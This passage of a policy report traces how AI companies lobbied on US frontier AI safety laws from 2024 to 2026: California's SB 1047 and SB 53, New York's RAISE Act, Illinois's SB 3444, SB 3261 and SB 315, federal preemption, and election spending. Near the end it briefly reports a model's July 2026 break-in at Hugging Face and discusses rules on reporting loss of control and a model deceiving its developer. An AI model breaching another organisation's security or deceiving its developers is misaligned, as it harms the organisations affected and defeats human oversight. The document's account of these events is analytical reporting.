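| SB 53 (California) | No | No | 15 days | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | 72 hours | $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No | No | None | None stated | Back in the Assignments committee since May 2026 |
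| SB 3261 (Illinois) | Yes | Yearly | 15 days | $1 million | Not enacted |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Yearly, from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### SB 1047 and the companies that opposed it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have been the first American law to require companies that build large-scale models to test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024).

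The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would judge the risk itself, but the state attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

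In the final version, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing to train the model, and later violations could cost up to 30 percent. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government because they affect national security. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

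Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety plans for chemical and biological weapons and a proposed state Board of Frontier Models, but objected to a state being in charge of them, not to how they would work. He proposed no amendments in the letter, though OpenAI may have suggested some privately, since Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement.

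The argument for federal rules has some merit. Federal agencies know far more about weapons than California does, and Sam Altman had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency the year before. But the three bills in Congress that Kwon named would have given legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, shared computing with researchers and paid for AI education, and none would have stopped OpenAI from releasing anything. Nine months later, Altman argued against requiring federal approval before release, too.

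Wiener also said that his bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", as *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress* reported. At a summit in Seoul that May, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have turned something close to that promise into law. But the companies had not promised to answer to an attorney general or pay penalties, which were the parts of the bill that would have burdened them most.

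Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights, because a developer could be responsible for what other people did with a modified copy. This was the company objection most closely tied to the bill's text. Meta had more reason to raise it than OpenAI did, because Meta published the weights of its best models.

Elon Musk, by contrast, posted on social media on 26 August that the bill was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed supporting a bill that his rival opposed, and the post took little effort. Still, his own company, xAI, stood to lose because it was building models large enough for the bill to cover, and he was the only owner of a major AI developer to back the bill plainly.

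### Anthropic's amendments and the veto

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes they caused, not for weak safety plans before anything went wrong. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, a court could consider how good the company's plan had been. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule that operators of large computing clusters check their customers' identities.

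Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety tests worked, so officials might force everyone to use poor ones. This was plausible in 2024. But a penalty imposed after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims, and the damage might exceed what the company could pay.

A committee of the Assembly had already reworked the bill that summer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed yearly outside audits and wanted to put the Frontier Model Division under a board. In August, Wiener accepted further amendments that met several of Anthropic's requests:

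- They abolished the Division but kept the board.
- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties before a harm or an imminent threat, though he could still ask a court to stop a company.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" and no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- False statements to the state would no longer expose developers to prosecution for perjury.
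- Companies that spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model were exempt.

On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying. Anthropic had asked for a weaker bill and received much of what it wanted, but gave the result only cautious support, short of an endorsement. Still, it had said in advance which changes would alter its position, and its position changed when Wiener made them. That makes its complaints about the drafting easier to believe than those of companies that named no acceptable version.

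Some independent critics also thought the bill was poorly drafted. In a letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the science of testing AI was too immature for the duties the bill imposed (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

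Lofgren's objection was reasonable, but the companies could not easily rely on it because they had promised in Seoul to run such tests. Newsom's objection would have justified covering more models, which no large developer had asked for. SB 1047 had drafting problems that explain why a company might have asked for changes. They don't explain OpenAI's letter, because Kwon's argument would have applied equally to a perfectly drafted state bill.

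### SB 53 and OpenAI's request for another route

Wiener returned in January 2025 with SB 53, which at first mainly protected whistleblowers. In July, after an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency, he added duties for developers. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, tell the state about serious incidents and send it regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally, but SB 53 does not ban any release.

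Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature passed it. The company said that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and that competition could lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure if there were no law. Its statement implied that the bill would require few changes from Anthropic. But its argument about competition was sound, because a law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by publishing less.

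OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor attacked it by name. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its head of global affairs asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it already had a federal agreement and had announced that it would sign the code.

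It is reasonable to want to avoid writing the same report for three governments, but Lehane's proposal would have let a company comply by signing a document, whether or not it met an equivalent standard. The European code at least has a binding law behind it. The federal agreements were voluntary, and a company could have used one to satisfy California while publishing much less than SB 53 required. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever rules suit it best.

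Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily, which doesn't look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. The legislature granted most of this exemption through the $500 million threshold. Some small companies supported the bill, including Elicit, a research software company whose chief executive praised it in a California Senate press release.

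Two large trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Meta called the law a positive step after the signing, when its support could no longer affect whether the bill passed.

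#### The subpoenas

While legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven such groups. One was Encode, a small advocacy group that had helped sponsor SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena that covered his messages about the bill. He made this public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53.

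Kwon replied that the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its corporate structure. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

OpenAI's subpoena asked Encode about Musk's money, which is an ordinary question in a lawsuit against Musk. It is much harder to see why OpenAI also needed Encode's messages about SB 53, a state safety bill, unless it suspected that Musk was behind the bill too. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that this did not seem great. The subpoenas do not show that OpenAI was trying to defeat SB 53, which passed. But responding to a legal demand takes a small group's time and money whatever the motive, and OpenAI sent this one to a sponsor of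 SB 53 while asking Newsom for a way around the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had no position on the bill but criticised it as too broad. He worried that it could bring large fines for technical mistakes and harm smaller companies. His concern about fines was fair, but the one about smaller companies was weak because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. In Brussels in 2020, Google had made a similar appeal on behalf of small companies.

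Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for months before she signed the bill in December 2025. The agreed version took most of its wording from SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office to oversee developers. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says an audit requirement was "quietly stripped" during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

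OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the version that Hochul signed. Anthropic's support is consistent with Clark's complaint about fines, which the changes had largely addressed. But both companies expressed support only after the bill had lost its strictest provisions, and neither is known to have objected to the removal of the release ban.

### Two bills in Illinois

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Its main provision would shield a developer from liability if the developer's model helped to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or caused at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or by acting on its own. The shield would apply only if the developer had published and followed a safety plan, had published a report on the model, and had not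 caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A company usually has to pay for harm it causes through carelessness, and some courts make it pay for harm from very dangerous activities even if it was careful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that SB 3444 set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The bill's liability shield was narrow, and a family could still have sued over a single death, but it covered exactly the disasters that AI safety laws exist to prevent.

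SB 3444 also offered an easier way to qualify, by counting a developer with a similar safety plan as compliant if it agreed to the EU's code or let a federal agency evaluate its models under a suitable agreement. Lehane had asked California for nearly the same thing in 2025, which would have excused OpenAI from state paperwork. The Illinois version would instead have protected the company from lawsuits after a catastrophe.

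OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill in April, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Fernandez exaggerated, since the bill did not protect companies from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct, but he was right that its main effect was to limit their liability.

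Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. It is the strictest bill that either company is known to have supported. It would bar large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its safety plan and list any promises too vague to check. Companies with popular chatbots would have to publish plans for protecting children and report deaths and injuries.

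As introduced, SB 3261 would let the attorney general seek up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider for each violation, such as failing to report a child's death, but it would give families no new right to sue. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable if a chatbot caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, but the introduced text contains no such rule.

Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is some evidence that it sincerely wanted regulation, because the bill's release ban would have limited its own products. But the Senate had sent the bill to a subcommittee in February and the legislature never passed it, so Anthropic never had to comply with the ban.

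### OpenAI changes course and Illinois passes SB 315

By late May, Lehane was saying that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 made writing a safety plan and publishing a report conditions for getting the shield and did not otherwise require them, so without the shield almost nothing would have remained for OpenAI to support. The bill had only about twelve short provisions, and OpenAI had defended its approach to reporters, which makes an oversight less likely even for a company with many bills to follow.

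Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* offered the simpler explanation that OpenAI "may have seen which way the wind is blowing". The Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and the bill has not moved since.

OpenAI and Anthropic then ended up on the same side of SB 315, which both endorsed before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to endorse the bill. The Daily Herald reported that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

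Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws and has the same $500 million revenue threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies yearly outside audits as the main addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report with any justified redactions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

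The audit checks only whether a company has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out, some developers' frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which commit them to nothing. Auditors could still report such wording under SB 315, but SB 3261 would have required them to.

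Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315 because there were no certified auditors or settled methods for auditing AI safety. The delay until 2028 partly addresses this objection. Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners, so these companies helped fund opposition to audits without having to state it themselves. This funding doesn't prove that Google opposed SB 315, but Google is not known to have contradicted the group.

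### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

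The gap described in the request is real, and Illinois has it too. Under SB 315, a loss of control counts as a serious incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify. SB 3261 would have covered any loss of control that showed such an increase in risk, even if nobody was hurt.

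OpenAI's proposal would give the company a new duty that its 2025 letter would have let it avoid. It is unclear how much work this would add, because OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules after the break-in and may have been planning this monitoring anyway. The proposed definition is also narrow. It covers the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI but might miss a model that sabotaged its developer's own systems.

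### Two explanations for the companies' positions

A dash in the table below means that the company has no known public position.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply in 2025; asked to strengthen it in 2026 | Supported the signed version | Supported, then disavowed the shield | — | Supported |
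| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Supported | Criticised the first version; supported the signed one | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | — | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after signing | — | — | — | — |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Supported | — | — | — | — | — |

One explanation is that AI companies accept transparency but resist liability and government control over releases. OpenAI's record mostly fits. It opposed SB 1047, supported a liability shield and backed the two transparency laws that passed after California's. But it also asked for a way around SB 53, which was purely a transparency law. Anthropic's record fits less well. It tried to limit enforcement before harm under SB 1047, but it wanted companies to remain responsible for catastrophes, and in 2026 it opposed the liability shield and supported a release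 ban. None of the six bills required prior approval, so the companies' positions on them don't establish how either would respond to a licensing requirement.

Another explanation is that companies support laws that require what they already do. Anthropic said as much about SB 53. SB 3261 states that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The pattern extends beyond catastrophic risk. When OpenAI (2026) backed SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of chatbots, it told Newsom that the bill built on measures the company had "long supported and advanced" through its products.

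This explanation accounts for more of the table, but it has gaps. OpenAI already published a safety framework when it asked for another route around SB 53, so existing practice was not enough to win its support. Both companies also accepted the audits in SB 315, which go beyond what any earlier law had required. The other duties in SB 315 added little by then, because California's law was in force and New York's was on the way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws a de facto national standard. Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy work now centred on passing similar laws in several states. Such laws would keep that standard uniform and might make a stricter one less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent money on elections and argued over whether a federal law should override state laws.

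A law that only requires what companies already do still has some value, because without it a company can abandon the practice, as Google abandoned its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Under SB 315, a developer can still weaken its safety framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. From 2028, an auditor will also check whether the developer follows its current framework.

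A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the models' catastrophic risks as well as whether the company had followed its own plan. Anthropic already disagrees with other large technology companies about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

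## Federal preemption and election money, 2025 to 2026

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. Congress could override all three with a single clause in a federal law, and several AI companies had been asking for one since early 2025. Some of these companies, along with their executives and investors, also spent heavily on the elections that would decide who wrote the clause.

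### What one national standard can mean

Companies that want preemption usually say they want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. For example, Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, while California and New York do not require them. Congress could require audits everywhere and let states ask for more, which would strengthen the law in 49 states, but companies would still face different rules in different places. Congress could instead create one standard by requiring audits and forbidding states from adding anything. It could also create one by forbidding states from requiring audits without passing a federal requirement, in which case no company would have to be audited.

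Timing matters too. If a law blocks state rules immediately and its federal duties start two years later, developers have two years with neither.

A reasonable argument for uniform rules is that complying with fifty different state laws costs more than complying with one, especially for small firms. The argument is weaker for laws on catastrophic risk, because the three existing laws are similar and exempt small developers.

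### What the companies told the White House in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. In response, OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership with the federal government that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would test members' models and give members classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

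OpenAI's submission did not include the licensing agency that Sam Altman had requested in 2023. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, remarked that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago". He also noted that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to similar testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore offering little new in exchange for relief from state law. Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, offered California much the same deal five months later.

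OpenAI justified the request by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The count covers AI bills of every kind, most of which never become law.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models in favour of a "unified national framework". It did not say what the framework would require of developers, beyond a focus on national security. For particular uses of AI, it wanted the government to build on existing rules, "intervening directly only where demonstrably necessary". Google also argued, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It had made a similar argument to the European Commission in 2020.

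Meta spent most of its submission defending open models. It also warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Neither PYMNTS nor Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists preemption among Microsoft's requests or mentions the licensing agency Microsoft had wanted in 2023, though short summaries can leave things out. IBM asked for a law to preempt state AI laws.

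Axios reported that TechNet, a trade group, wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Once those laws were blocked, a company content with having no rules would have no reason to help Congress write any. If Congress had to agree on a standard before preempting state laws, the same company would have to support one to get preemption.

Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption. It asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, and wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. This is the clearest request for a binding duty on developers in any of these submissions, though it depends on evidence the government had yet to gather. Anthropic also made requests that served its business interests. It asked for tighter limits on chip exports,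 which would slow its Chinese competitors, and for federal agencies to buy much more AI.

### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the freeze as a condition on funding. His version set aside $500 million to support AI deployment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and would have required states that took a share to accept the freeze. Governors, state attorneys general and advocacy groups from the left and right objected. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed to exempt some kinds of state law, but she withdrew her support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps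 AI Moratorium*.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The vote count exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the freeze, so even Cruz must have voted to remove it. After the deal with Blackburn collapsed, supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the freeze. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work together on a federal framework.

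Broadband Breakfast reported that large technology companies had pushed for the freeze. *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporters of preemption. The institute found no position for xAI. The evidence for the three supporters comes largely from their March submissions, which don't prove that each company wanted this particular freeze. OpenAI, for instance, had asked for relief only from rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that joined its partnership.

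Anthropic lobbied against the freeze, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the freeze would have spared both Anthropic and its competitors from state rules. Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards, and has called preemption "too blunt". That criticism might not apply to a narrower law, so Anthropic did not necessarily oppose all federal preemption.

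### An executive order and stricter drafts

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed after opposition from both parties.

In December 2025 President Trump announced a "ONE RULE" executive order to preempt state AI laws. OpenAI had already weakened the legal case for it in a March submission. National Law Review pointed to a footnote in which the company conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The order Trump signed directed officials to draft a policy framework for Congress but did not cancel the state laws.

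The White House published the framework in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. The table compares these proposals with the freeze of 2025.

| Proposal | State laws | Federal duties for developers |
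|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No regulation of AI for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress overrides those that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | No laws on developing AI models for three years | Address and disclose catastrophic risks; audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Congress overrides them | A duty of care; the government can block unsafe models |

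Obernolte and Trahan's ban covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their draft was stricter on audits than any state law, but it would have stopped states from going further, for example by banning the release of models with unreasonable risks. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

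The Senate draft was the strictest of the four. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined preemption with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The power to block a model is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. A company that sincerely wants one strong national standard should find this kind of bargain attractive, but one that mainly wants to be rid of state laws would have preferred the 2025 House bill. Neither draft has become law.

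### Two networks of donors

Most of the election money came from two networks of political groups, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together gave $50 million, according to election filings cited in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026).

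The group said it sought candidates who would support a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". It also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". One of its candidates, Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, wants Congress to block state AI laws. Two others, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington State, opposed "heavy-handed" regulation on their websites. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit, used advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard.

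Public First, a network that supports tighter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to one of the network's groups, Public First Action, which opposes preemption. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Meta set up its own groups for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a super PAC for California. Spending totals for congressional races don't include state races, so they understate how much the industry spent on elections.

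### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York City in 2026. The June Democratic primary in the 12th District was the most expensive contest between the two networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

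Sledge (2026) used federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* to calculate that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. By Sledge's count, that was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the congressional primaries.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the group probably gained little on policy. It may have gained more by frightening legislators elsewhere, who now know that sponsoring a state AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile spending in a later campaign. But Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so legislators might equally conclude that sponsoring such a bill attracts money. A single race with several candidates can't show whether either network's spending changed the result.

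The race was awkward for OpenAI, which had supported the signed version of the RAISE Act. Six months after the signing, a group funded by OpenAI's president and one of the company's investors was spending millions to defeat a congressional candidate who had co-written the law.

### The November results

After the primaries, the two networks spent much less. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. A group can claim a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and members of Congress who are grateful for the support are still useful to it.

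The competitive race it spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an interest in that reading, and Bores, the candidate it was known to have spent the most to support, had also lost. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Many of them would probably have lost whatever the AI groups did, because Democrats won both houses of Congress that night.

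AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What Brockman's donation shows about OpenAI

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity, and it wrote in a 2026 blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Brockman defended himself in a 2025 post on X, writing that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation. It means being thoughtful."

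Brockman has the same right as anybody else to spend his own money on politics, and his views may differ from OpenAI's. Some OpenAI employees criticised his $25 million donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July 2026 a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. If Brockman's donation is evidence of OpenAI's position, then in principle so is the employees' money.

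But unlike them, Brockman runs the company. He was also among the executives who signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement for their companies in 2026, so he can speak for OpenAI when he and the company want him to. OpenAI had already asked the White House for the super PAC's main goal, preemption of state laws, under its own name in March 2025, so the donation adds little about the company's position on preemption. It reveals more about how far one of OpenAI's leaders would go, because the company had never publicly proposed punishing legislators who wrote safety bills.

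Brockman's claim about being thoughtful is coherent, since many people want some AI rules and not others. But in making it he named no rule he would accept, and Leading the Future's "strong, responsible" framework is no more specific. A better test would be whether the group spent money to help a candidate who had written a strict federal bill.

The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million in early 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that they had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times made the message public at the end of September. He told staff he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. He had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

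Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal, which fits Brockman's message. The message is good evidence that the donation had become embarrassing, but not that he had changed his mind about regulation. There are no reports that he asked for the first $25 million back.

### Anthropic's interest in its own spending

Anthropic's donation reveals more about the company than Brockman's does about OpenAI, because Anthropic itself was the donor. For the same reason, the question of self-interest applies more directly to Anthropic's donation.

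Anthropic has commercial reasons to protect state laws. The laws it supported in California and Illinois cost it fairly little and also bind its main competitors. Its reputation for caution may help it attract customers and staff, and $40 million for AI safeguards is good publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be two of the largest offerings ever, so both have reason to care about their image. Anthropic is also in open conflict with the Pentagon, so allies in Congress would be useful to it.

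On the other hand, a company that wanted only rules that are cheap to follow would do better to support preemption. It could ask Congress to write its current practices into a mild federal law and block state laws. By defending the states' powers, Anthropic exposes itself to future laws it may dislike, so its opposition to preemption is better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53. The risk is smaller if Anthropic expects other states to keep copying laws it helped to shape.

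Sledge reported that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go towards elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the contribution as restricted to policy education. The restriction formally separates Anthropic from the campaign for Bores, but if Public First Action would have spent $20 million on policy education anyway, a $20 million gift frees the same amount for something else. The restriction works as intended if the group would have spent nothing on education without the gift. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the group's budget and the names of its other donors.

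Amodei gave $1 million with no reported restriction. By the standard applied to Brockman, this was a personal gift from someone who also speaks for his company. It was much smaller than Brockman's, but Amodei and Anthropic both funded the same cause. If OpenAI bears some responsibility for its president's donation, Anthropic also bears some for the Public First network's election campaigns.

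## AI companies ask for binding limits in 2026, and sign a voluntary accord

In June 2026, while the two donor networks were fighting over Alex Bores, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI. By the end of November, the heads of both companies had gone further and asked for limits on how fast or how far the technology advances. Congress had enacted none of these proposals, but the companies had signed an unenforceable one-page accord at the White House.

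### Two plans for a federal law

OpenAI published its framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, and then stop states from setting their own rules on "the same frontier safety risks". It called this plan "reverse federalism". The matching state laws that OpenAI had been promoting would become the draft for the federal law that replaced them.

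Large developers would have to publish safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year, and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate models before release. These requirements went further than the voluntary partnership OpenAI had offered the White House in March 2025.

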